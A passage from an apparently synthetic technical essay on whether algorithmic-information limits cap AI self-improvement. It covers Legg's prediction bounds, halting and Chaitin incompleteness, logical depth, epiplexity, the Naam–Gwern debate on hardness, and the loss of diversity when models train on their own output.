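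This objection works against atroyn's original wording, which does not require the program to be closed. It does not work against the repaired argument, because children and evolving species both take in information from outside. Alan Turing's "child machine", which Hall mentions as an early proposal for AI, was also meant to learn from human teachers. In evolution, mutation supplies random changes, and the environment determines which survive.

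But the same repair exempts nearly every AI system anyone would want to build, because a program that reads documents, runs experiments or draws random numbers is not closed either. Suppose an agent whose program has a complexity of 10^7 bits receives a million incompressible bits per second. After ten seconds, its input contains as much information as its program. Most real input is far more repetitive, so it would take longer, but the bound on closed programs doesn't apply in either case.

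Defenders of the argument therefore have to choose between a version that would also rule out children's intellectual development and one that does not apply to an AI with an internet connection.

Evolution inside a simulation is a better test because no information enters from outside. In Yudkowsky's tournament of simulated organisms, the winner's complexity can exceed that of the program running the tournament by at most a constant. Yet the winner can be far better at the competition than the organisms in the first round, which is consistent with the theorem. The repaired argument wrongly implies that such progress is impossible, and the only premise that could cause this error is the one that ties performance to complexity.

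Real evolution is a less decisive counterexample. If the system is the whole universe, nothing lies outside it, yet capable organisms appeared. However, if quantum events are truly random, they have been adding bits throughout the history of life, and a defender of the argument could attribute the organisms' appearance to those bits.

The objection is harder to answer for arguments based on the difficulty of computation. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, another LessWrong post, conjectures that designing a general intelligence takes an enormous amount of computation, which raises the question of how evolution managed it with limited resources. Information from the environment does not obviously answer that question. The post's explanation is that success was extremely unlikely but still happens somewhere in an infinite universe, and only the places where it happened contain anyone to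 notice. The argument from complexity needs no such explanation, since the environment can supply the missing bits.

For a real agent, it may be unclear which program the argument is about. An interpreter, which runs any program given to it as data, has a small fixed complexity, but with the right data it can do anything a much more complex program can. The same problem arises for a person who looks things up in Wikipedia. As one reply to atroyn observed, either the person's "code" includes Wikipedia and anyone who might edit it before the next visit, or the code's complexity doesn't fully measure what the person can do.

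## Tasks for which complexity does set a ceiling

Some tasks require a program about as complex as the hardest case it has to handle, even though a better predictor need not be more complex. Theorems establish this for predicting sequences, deciding whether programs halt, and proving that strings are complex. Each proof adds a few instructions to a program that supposedly does the task, which produces a case that the original program cannot handle.

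### Predicting every simple sequence

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. Each sequence is infinite but generated by some program, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows unlimited time, memory and data, so only the predictor's own complexity can limit it, meaning the complexity of its behaviour rather than of its text.

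For every predictor p, there is a sequence on which p is always wrong. We can generate it by starting with the empty string and repeatedly appending the opposite of the bit p predicts next. For example, if p predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, it is wrong about every bit of the simple alternating sequence 101010...

The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a fixed number of instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence cannot be one of them. Its complexity must be more than n, and therefore

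K(p) > n − c.

Letting a predictor make random choices does not help, because one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor is less likely to predict. On that sequence, the predictor does no better than guessing.

Some predictors come close to this limit. Legg's construction uses the number h of programs of at most n bits that generate infinite sequences. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. It then follows one that matches the k bits so far. Without h, it could not tell when to stop waiting for programs that have stalled. Once k is large enough, only the right h programs get this far, and the data single out the correct one. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes few bits more than n:

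K(p) < n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) + c.

For n = 1,000, the simplest such predictor has a complexity between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, give or take the constants.

Suppose a program's performance is the largest n for which it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Then B(k), the best performance available at complexity k, is about k. A closed agent of complexity k1 can never produce a successor whose performance exceeds k1 by more than a constant. There is no best predictor, because a more complex one can always learn a larger family of sequences.

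### Deciding which programs halt

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A program can do so for all programs up to a given length, but Yudkowsky mentions in *Complexity and Intelligence* that this length can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant. He gives no proof, but the limit follows from the usual argument about halting.

Suppose a solver S correctly decides whether each program of up to n bits halts. Let D be a program that contains S and can reproduce its own text, using a standard programming trick. D runs S on that text, then loops forever if S outputs yes and halts if S outputs no. S is therefore wrong about D, so D must be longer than n bits. If D contains the shortest version of S, D is K(S) + c bits long for some constant c, so K(S) > n − c.

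Again, a program can nearly reach the limit. *Forbidden Information* credits Barzdin with observing that a solver only needs to know the slowest halting program of up to n bits. The solver can store this program, run it until it halts and count the steps. Any other program of up to n bits still running after that many steps will never halt.

The halting probability Ω contains the same information in another form. Chaitin defined it as the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the first 10,000 bits of Ω are enough to determine which programs shorter than 10,000 bits halt. One runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−l) to a total whenever a program of length l halts. Once the total reaches the value of the first 10,000 bits, no other program shorter than 10,000 bits will halt, because it would push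 the total above Ω.

For an agent building a halting solver, information about Ω matters more than complexity as such. A solver for all programs up to n bits contains nearly n bits of information about Ω, because whether Ω exceeds a given number is a halting question. By information non-growth, neither computation nor random bits can be expected to supply that information. Without input, an agent with a complexity of 10^7 bits but only 200 bits of information about Ω cannot be expected to build a successor that decides halting for all programs up to a length well above 200 bits.

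### Proving that a string is complex

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof, and a program can list everything that follows from them. Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any such theory that includes basic arithmetic and proves only true statements, there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove K(x) > c for any string x. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) sets out the proof, which resembles the paradox of "the first number that nobody can name in under a billion words".

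Suppose the axioms and rules take 10,000 bits to describe. Consider a program that goes through all proofs in order until it finds one that K(x) > 20,000 for some string x, then prints x. It needs the 10,000 bits, about 23 bits for the number 20,000 and some fixed instructions. If those instructions take fewer than 9,900 bits, the whole program is shorter than 20,000 bits. Any string it printed would have a complexity below 20,000, contradicting the proof. The program therefore never finds such a proof.

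Yet almost all strings of 30,000 bits are this complex.

The same argument covers all the successors of a closed agent at once. One program can run the agent and list every statement that the agent and its successors ever make. If all these statements are true, neither the agent nor any successor can state that a particular string's complexity exceeds that of the agent's starting state by more than a constant.

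In *Godel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) argued more broadly that a theorem cannot follow from axioms that contain less information than it does. He wanted to be able to say that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. On this view, the complexity of the axioms measures a theory's strength, and the constant c reflects that strength.

Raatikainen rejects both claims. A long, irregular list of equations of the form n = n is very complex, but all of them follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Conversely, the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, appear simpler than those of primitive recursive arithmetic, which is far weaker.

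The constant c is no better as a measure. Chaitin's proof gives a value of c that is large enough but not necessarily the smallest. Raatikainen, who measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list, shows that the smallest value is determined by the first program that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. The theory cannot rule out that this program will eventually print x, so it cannot prove that x requires a later program.

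Adding a finite number of facts of the form "this program never halts" to a very weak arithmetic can therefore give it the same constant as second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. With one more such fact, the weak theory has the higher constant, though it still proves hardly any mathematics. Renumbering the programs can even make the constant zero for every sound theory from basic arithmetic to ZFC. Michiel van Lambalgen had made a similar criticism in 1989, pointing to infinitely many theories of increasing strength that share one constant.

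The dispute continued on a mailing list in 2001, where Joe Shipman defended the idea that a theory's strength ultimately depends on its information content, and Raatikainen strongly disagreed. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) considered a new way to vindicate Chaitin's claims, using later refinements of the theorem.

Raatikainen's examples seem to show decisively that the constant does not measure a theory's strength, but the ceiling still holds. On any fixed universal machine, no sound theory can prove that a string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant. A weak theory with long axioms can prove only lower bounds far below that ceiling.

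### Powerful predictors without proofs

Legg uses a similar argument to show that, beyond some level, it is impossible to prove that a predictor is powerful. Some consistent formal theories can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". A program can search such a theory's proofs for one that establishes this statement for some predictor p, then print p. The program needs only the theory, n and some fixed instructions, so p's complexity is at most a constant plus a few times log n. But a predictor this powerful has a complexity of about n. These bounds conflict for large n, so the theory contains no such proof. Legg estimates that the limit is at an n of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and universal machine.

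Such predictors do exist, and the construction that uses h gives one. Its instructions are easy to write, but for large n the theory cannot prove the value of h. Someone who guessed the right value would have a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n, but could not prove that it does.

Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He extends the result to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximise future rewards and so have to predict those rewards.

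### What the ceilings restrict

These ceilings apply to success on every member of a family and imply little about individual cases. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, although the sequence is far more complex than the program. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed string, however long and random the string.

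Learning some individual sequences also requires a complex predictor. Legg constructs a sequence with a complexity of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He first builds a predictor that always makes the same prediction as whichever of the short predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then takes the sequence on which this combined predictor is always wrong. Whichever short predictor it copies makes another mistake, so all of them make infinitely many.

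Sequences that need complex predictors are so slow to compute that Legg calls them "practically impossible to compute". He shows that one small predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. For n = 100, that limit is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

The small predictor is impractically slow, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. Predictors with a time limit face a different form of the ceiling, since a sequence that defeats a fast predictor takes little longer to generate than the predictor takes to run. In a contest where an agent has to guess its opponent's next move, an opponent with a copy of the agent's program and a little more computing time could win every round.

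Most programs fall far below these ceilings. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states (a measure of its size) solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. Commenters pointed out that such a machine must exist, because it only needs enough states to count the steps taken by the longest-running 50-state machine that halts, plus some fixed machinery. Yudkowsky conceded the point but replied that a superintelligence still had no reasonable way of finding such a machine, by thought or from experience, without using a method that was bound to make a mistake at some point.

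### Whether outside input can raise mathematical ability

*Complexity and Intelligence* argues that if complexity limits a closed program, letting information in rarely helps with mathematics. A light in the sky might flash correct answers to halting questions, but an agent that could not check the answers would have no reason to believe them. An agent that could check them could also have found them alone, given unlimited time. Yudkowsky concludes that going beyond a closed system "basically requires that the environment be magic" and that the agent be born with faith in that magic.

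In a comment on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai called this an important error, though he did not think it affected the essay's main argument. He thought an agent could come to trust a black box that answers halting questions, even if the agent had no faith in it at first. Yudkowsky replied that the agent cannot easily check an answer of "does not halt", so the box might be only slightly smarter than the agent.

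Dai answered that the agent can use the box to obtain proofs. The agent writes a program that searches for a proof of some statement and halts only if the first bit of that proof is 1. It then asks the box whether the program halts, and repeats this for each later bit. The agent can check the finished proof itself. Enough correct proofs would be evidence that the box is neither guessing nor just slightly smarter than the agent.

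This evidence is never conclusive, because a closed search that ran long enough could have found the same proofs. A very powerful ordinary computer might pass every such test and still be wrong about programs that never halt but cannot be proved not to. But Yudkowsky himself traces mathematical belief back to induction. In his account, the first intelligent beings trust the axioms of arithmetic because these have never produced a contradiction. By that standard, Dai seems right that an agent does not need faith, as long as it does not start out certain that such a box is impossible.

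Dai (2009) raised a related question in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, asking how an AI should deal with uncertainty if it cannot use a universal prior such as Solomonoff's. Yudkowsky replied that this prior does not assume a computable universe and is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, including that of someone who reasons about uncomputable things. If so, a reasoner with this prior should predict the box's answers almost as well as Dai could, whatever either of them believed about the box.

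Levin's *Forbidden Information* considers whether such a box could exist. Gödel had hoped that mathematicians could settle every clear yes-or-no question by continuing to recognise new axioms as evident. His incompleteness theorem shows that no program can list a consistent and complete set of axioms for arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out other means. Levin points out that things no program can produce may still be easy to obtain. For example, no short program can print a long incompressible string, but rolling dice almost always produces one. Similarly, no program can complete a certain artificial theory, but choosing at random between pairs of axioms completes it with a probability of 99%.

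Levin proves that any consistent set of answers to all n-bit questions in arithmetic contains nearly n bits of information about one particular sequence, which can be taken to be Ω. An algorithm that uses random bits therefore finds such a set with a probability of roughly 2^(−n), about the same as its chance of guessing n bits correctly.

Levin's postulate about the library of all mathematical publications, which he calls the Independence Postulate, covers every physical source, so it also rules out the possibility that the information already exists somewhere in the physical world. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) separates the mathematical part of Levin's argument from the philosophical part. Given the postulate, no physical process can produce a completion of arithmetic.

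The postulate allows a source to contain a small amount of information about the target, up to the combined length of the target's definition and the directions to the source. If 1,000 bits define Ω and 300 bits are enough to locate the light in the sky, the light could reveal up to about 1,300 bits of Ω, plus a constant. Those bits would be enough to decide whether a program halts if it is up to roughly that length, but not if it is much longer.

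Levin compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which is also unprovable. He extends the non-growth laws to physical processes in general because complicated processes seem to reduce to simpler ones, which are deterministic or random. An unlimited source of mathematical information would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. Levin's postulate supports Yudkowsky's doubt that such a light exists. Dai's objection is about what an agent could reasonably believe if it found one.

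The dispute also assumes unlimited computing time. Another commenter noted that if checking proofs is much easier than finding them, as most computer scientists believe, an agent with limited time could gain a great deal from a more powerful environment without taking its claims on trust. Yudkowsky agreed that a larger environment can surpass such an agent in mathematics. A real agent can therefore use a textbook to learn mathematics that it would never have had time to work out itself.

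## What computation adds without new information

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network takes up megabytes.

A copy of AlphaZero that has played one game plays hardly better than at random, while a copy that has played 10^20 games would beat any human. Yet the two copies have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity if their random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. One short program can then produce either copy, given the number of games, and any number up to 10^20 takes at most about 80 bits to write down.

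The complexities are so close because the definition of K sets no limit on running time. At a million games per second, 10^20 games would take about three million years, so the short program cannot replace the trained network in practice. The bound on closed programs allows gains of this kind, and describing them requires measures that account for running time.

### Counting the running time

Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

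Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t, over all programs p that output x within t steps.

Doubling the running time therefore raises Kt by as much as making the program one bit longer. This is because Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time that a blind search needs to produce x. Suppose the search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the total time. A program of length l that needs t steps will then finish once the whole search has run for t × 2^l = 2^(l + log t) steps.

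If each of AlphaZero's games takes 10^12 steps, log t is about 40 bits after one game and 106 bits after 10^20 games. The difference is only 66 bits, but it represents a factor of 10^20 in time.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, treats a program's running time separately from its length. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) describe it as the minimum time in which a b-incompressible program, one that cannot be shortened by more than b bits, can compute a string. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. He treats programs as explanations of their output, so any explanation that produces such an object in fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions.

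A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because the quickest program contains the string itself, and that program can't be compressed. A program that contains all the weights of AlphaZero's trained network can also print them quickly, but it is millions of bits longer than one that computes them from the rules, the algorithm and the number of games. The network is therefore deep unless some short program produces the same weights quickly.

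Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation that eventually ends. An untrained AlphaZero with an instruction to play 10^20 games is ambitious, but it contains no evidence that anyone has played them.

Copying an object, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth, so the million random bits in a program's comment add almost no depth. A deep object need not be useful, because a long and pointless calculation can also produce one. Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if it makes many other interesting deep objects easy to compute. One example is a table of answers to a hard family of problems. Chaitin's Ω contains the answers to halting questions far more compactly, but extracting them takes so long that Ω counts as shallow and random.

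Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and there is no general way to prove that an object is shallow.

### What a limited observer can use

An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them. To an observer who cannot break the cipher, it is worthless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that reflects this. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the observer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of log 1/(the probability given to the actual outcome) that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. The usable information is the difference:

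I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise, processing can increase it.

For example, let X be two fair coin tosses and let Y be whether they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose the observer can only use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. No choice of weights does better than always predicting 50%, so the usable information is zero. If someone compares the tosses first and supplies the result as an input, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing X can therefore increase usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules this out for mutual information.

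Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from their product is apparently very hard. The primes therefore carry plenty of usable information about the product, but the product carries very little about the primes.

Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time a rule takes to run but not the time needed to find it. This matters for self-modification. AlphaZero's network takes no longer to choose a move after 10^20 games than after one, so a set V defined by running time would include the fully trained network from the start, and training would add nothing by this measure.

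### Half of a search

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a simpler example of the difference between the information in some data and the information a procedure has reached so far. A list has n positions, and one of them, chosen uniformly at random, carries a mark. The complete list determines the mark's position M, so it contains log n bits about M. A procedure has time to inspect only b positions.

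With probability b/n it finds the mark, and no uncertainty remains. With probability (n − b)/n it does not, and the mark is equally likely to be in any of the other n − b positions, which leaves log(n − b) bits of uncertainty. Subtracting the average remaining uncertainty from the original log n gives the information gained:

I = log n − ((n − b)/n) × log(n − b).

For n = 1,024 and b = 512, this is 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits. Half the time the procedure finds the mark, which yields all 10 bits. Otherwise, the inspections yield only 1 bit, by narrowing the mark to the 512 uninspected positions. A single inspection yields about 0.011 bits on average. After 1,023 inspections the total is always 10 bits, because if none of them finds the mark, it must be in the remaining position.

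The form of the data matters as much as the number of inspections. Suppose each position instead stored the number of marks up to that point. This list also contains exactly 10 bits about M, but ten inspections are enough, because each one rules out half of the remaining positions. Computing the running totals first requires going through the original list.

Zenil and colleagues generalise this as accessible information, the most information about M that any procedure within a budget b can extract from the data. It never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the mutual information between M and the complete data. They conclude that the data-processing inequality cannot help anyone choose between methods, because it sets the same upper limit for all of them. An agent that improves its search method can therefore keep gaining accessible information from fixed data until it reaches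 that limit, after which it needs new observations to gain more.

### Epiplexity

AlphaZero's case calls for a measure of how much structure there is to learn, as opposed to how much noise. Finzi and colleagues propose "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. Their starting point is the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of some data minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded with the model's help. They add a time limit. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data, and draw samples, within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

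|P| + E log 1/P(X).

The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The other term, E log 1/P*(X), is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what remains unpredictable to an observer with this much time.

A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A regular alternating sequence has little of either. Games played by the trained AlphaZero presumably have high epiplexity, because a program that predicts its moves within the time limit has to contain something like the trained weights, as there isn't time to repeat the training.

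The definition is meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes.

The first is that deterministic processing cannot create information, although pseudorandom generators, self-play and synthetic training data all seem to. If a generator stretches k random bits to n bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most k. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the time-bounded entropy is nearly n. A 256-bit seed can produce a million bits that are unpredictable in practice. The epiplexity stays close to constant, so all the added "information" is noise. Levin's Kt does not reflect this increase, because a short, fast program for the output exists even if the observer cannot find it.

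Another paradox is that language models predict English text better from left to right than from right to left, even though in Shannon's theory learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that order can matter for time-bounded entropy, assuming some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Predicting data can require a skill that was not needed to generate it. The author of a murder mystery can pick the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work it out from the clues. This example counters the last paradox, the claim that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated it.

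### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. They trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. The three programs were almost the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but they produced order, noise and learnable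 structure respectively.

The amount of structure depends on the observer's computing budget. In a further test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn shortcuts, such as how moving patterns collide. Epiplexity at first rose with computing power. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the rule itself, and epiplexity fell abruptly.

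To test the idea behind the murder mystery, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model. Hiding cells hardly complicates the program that generates the data, but the model has to infer what is missing. Its loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, and the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with the model trying all 2^h possibilities. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h.

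The chess experiment is closer to ordinary training. One set of models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another saw the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that saw the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random.

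The estimates are rough. The simpler method takes the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, assuming that a long, large fall in loss means the model has absorbed a lot. It usually gives a value several times larger than the more rigorous method, which trains a student model on a teacher's output and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the bit counts. The large values have little theoretical support, because the existence proof only shows that epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

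Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity does not guarantee that a model has learned anything useful for a given task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a later paper on learned representations, reports that how well an observer can predict a representation does not always match how effectively a later learner can use it.

Computation also does not create information about anything outside the system. AlphaZero can discover openings because they follow from the rules of chess, but it cannot learn from self-play which openings a particular opponent likes.

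### Why preprocessing helps real classifiers

Engineers often remove noise from images, or convert them into a more compact form, before a classifier sorts them. The data-processing inequality implies that this processing cannot add information about the correct label. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that it never helps an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities. They then study a classifier that has to learn from examples.

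In their model, each item consists of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The classes form round clouds of the same width around two different centres. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging N labelled examples and assigns a new item to the nearer centre. Let S be the squared distance from either centre to the midpoint between them, divided by the variance of each number. For large d, the error rate is approximately

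Q(√S / √(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4SN²))),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. As N grows, this approaches the ideal classifier's error rate, Q(√S).

The preprocessing reduces the d numbers to k while preserving the distance between the centres, so k replaces d in the formula. With S = 4, 100 examples per class and 10,000 numbers per item, the classifier is wrong about 29% of the time. Reducing the 10,000 numbers to 1,000 lowers the error rate to about 9%, compared with 2.3% for the ideal classifier. Each item then contains less information, but the classifier has fewer irrelevant numbers to average. In this approximation, the preprocessing lowers the error rate for every finite N if both classes have equally many examples.

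The benefit comes from additional data about the world as well as from computation. To find a suitable reduction, one has to know roughly in which direction the centres differ, and Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn this from many unlabelled examples. Their experiments on practical image classifiers, which varied the noise, the size of the training set and the balance between classes, showed trends consistent with the theory.

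### Limits that remain once time counts

Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The law is the counterpart, for logical depth, of Levin's non-growth laws for information.

The deterministic case follows from the definition. Suppose x is shallow, so some program p produces it quickly and is compressible by fewer than s bits. Suppose also that a q-bit converter quickly turns x into y. Running p and then the converter produces y quickly. This combined program is about q bits longer than p, and any short description of it would also give a short description of p. The combined program is therefore compressible by fewer than s + q bits, plus a constant, so y cannot be deep at any greater significance.

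A closed agent that starts shallow can thus acquire a deep successor only by performing the computing steps. Faster hardware shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of steps. An agent with access to the outside world can avoid most of the work by downloading a trained network, because the depth is already in the input. Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient, which would take geological time to produce bacteria by itself but soon fills with them if someone adds a single bacterium.

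The difficulty of particular problems sets another limit. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, but nobody has proved it. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n attempts, so a successor that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

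### Whether hardness caps self-improvement

The technologist Ramez Naam cited such difficulties to argue that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The writer Gwern quotes and answers Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

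Gwern replies that this can't be literally true, since the AI could copy itself. The 70% figure also seems to come from a mistake. It matches √2 (about 1.41) divided by 2, but by that rule a team at level 1 could not have built an AI at level 2.

Whether successive AIs can improve without limit can depend on whether each builder starts from scratch or from its own design, even if the difficulty of each level stays the same. Suppose level x takes x² units of work, and each builder works for the same length of time at a rate proportional to its level. A team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2. If every builder has to start from scratch, the levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, and never exceed 4. If each builder starts from its own design and only has to do the additional work, the levels run 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and continue without limit, with the increase per step approaching 1.5. A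 program that edits its own code is closer to the second case, though a completely new design might have to start over.

Gwern also reconstructs a more general argument, which he finds in Naam and in the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold. It holds that most tasks that need intelligence belong to hard complexity classes such as NP, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences, so AI will have small consequences too.

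He disputes nearly every step. The hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which practical tasks rarely require. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, and better code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. An AI may be able to obtain more computers as well.

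Small advantages can also have large effects. Based on their chess ratings, the 2016 version of the program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Even an AI with no advantage at any single task could run as millions of copies.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that if NP-complete problems are hard, they are probably hard for human brains too. To outdo people, machines would only need imperfect methods that work better than people's. For example, Go on boards of arbitrary size is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, but AlphaZero only needed to play better than people on a board of fixed size.

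These replies undercut the claim that computational hardness generally caps self-improvement, but they don't establish that self-improvement would be fast. Gwern himself concludes that establishing limits on an AI would require a much more detailed analysis linking computing resources to performance and performance to real-world results.

Cryptography is the main case where the replies about approximation and average difficulty fail. Cipher designers look for problems that are hard in typical cases, and a nearly correct key is usually useless. If a cipher is as strong as its designers hope, no feasible successor of a closed agent can read a message encrypted with it. An agent with access to the outside world may not need to break the cipher, though. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency often gets around encryption by tampering with hardware, exploiting software bugs or stealing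 keys.

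## Training on one's own output

AlphaZero trained on games it had played against itself and became far better at chess and Go, but in most experiments, language models that trained only on their predecessors' text became worse. Both kinds of system produce their own training data, so that alone can't explain the difference.

The data-processing inequality applies to both. Let M be the mechanism the agent wants to learn about, such as the process that generated its observations. Let D be the data it has observed, B its background knowledge, including its own program, and Y whatever it has after any amount of training on its own output. The agent computes Y from D and B, perhaps using random bits unrelated to M, so

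I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and nothing about the result reaches the agent. D and B then carry zero bits about the result, and so does Y. Even if the agent trains a successor on a million essays about how the coin landed, and that successor writes a million more to train the next, each successor's guess will still have a 50% chance of being right.

An agent can mistake its own output for evidence. Suppose it has seen ten tosses of a bent coin, seven of them heads, and estimates the chance of heads at 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If it then generates 1,000 tosses at 70% and counts them as observations, the standard error appears to fall to about 1.4 points. The agent now treats its estimate as ten times more precise, although the estimate is no closer to the truth.

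The inequality limits only the total information, so an agent can still gain accessible information from data whose implications it hasn't fully worked out, as AlphaZero does from the rules of chess.

### Learning to imitate oneself

Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of log 1/(the probability the model gave to the actual text). If a successor with distribution R trains on the output of a predecessor with distribution Q, its average loss is

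H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the predecessor's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that result from the successor's distribution R differing from Q. It is zero only if R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, concludes that matching one's own distribution is not in itself a way to improve.

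A real successor sees only a finite sample, which makes things worse. Suppose it reproduces exactly the frequencies in N outputs drawn from its predecessor, and define diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. Two random picks from the sample land on the same item with probability 1/N, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they are independent draws from the predecessor. On average, therefore,

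new diversity = (1 − 1/N) × old diversity.

With N = 1,000, each generation loses a thousandth of the remaining diversity, but after 1,000 generations about 37% is left, and after 5,000 less than 1%. Rare outputs disappear first. An output with a probability of one in 2,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from the first sample, and once it is gone, no later generation can produce it.

This drift does not favor correct answers, because the expected frequency of each output never changes. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, its distant successors will give a single answer every time, and that answer has a 70% chance of being correct.

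Larger samples slow the loss. If N starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, the total loss over all generations is only about 0.2%. The agent then needs exponentially more training and still learns nothing.

### Two claims that Zenil withdrew

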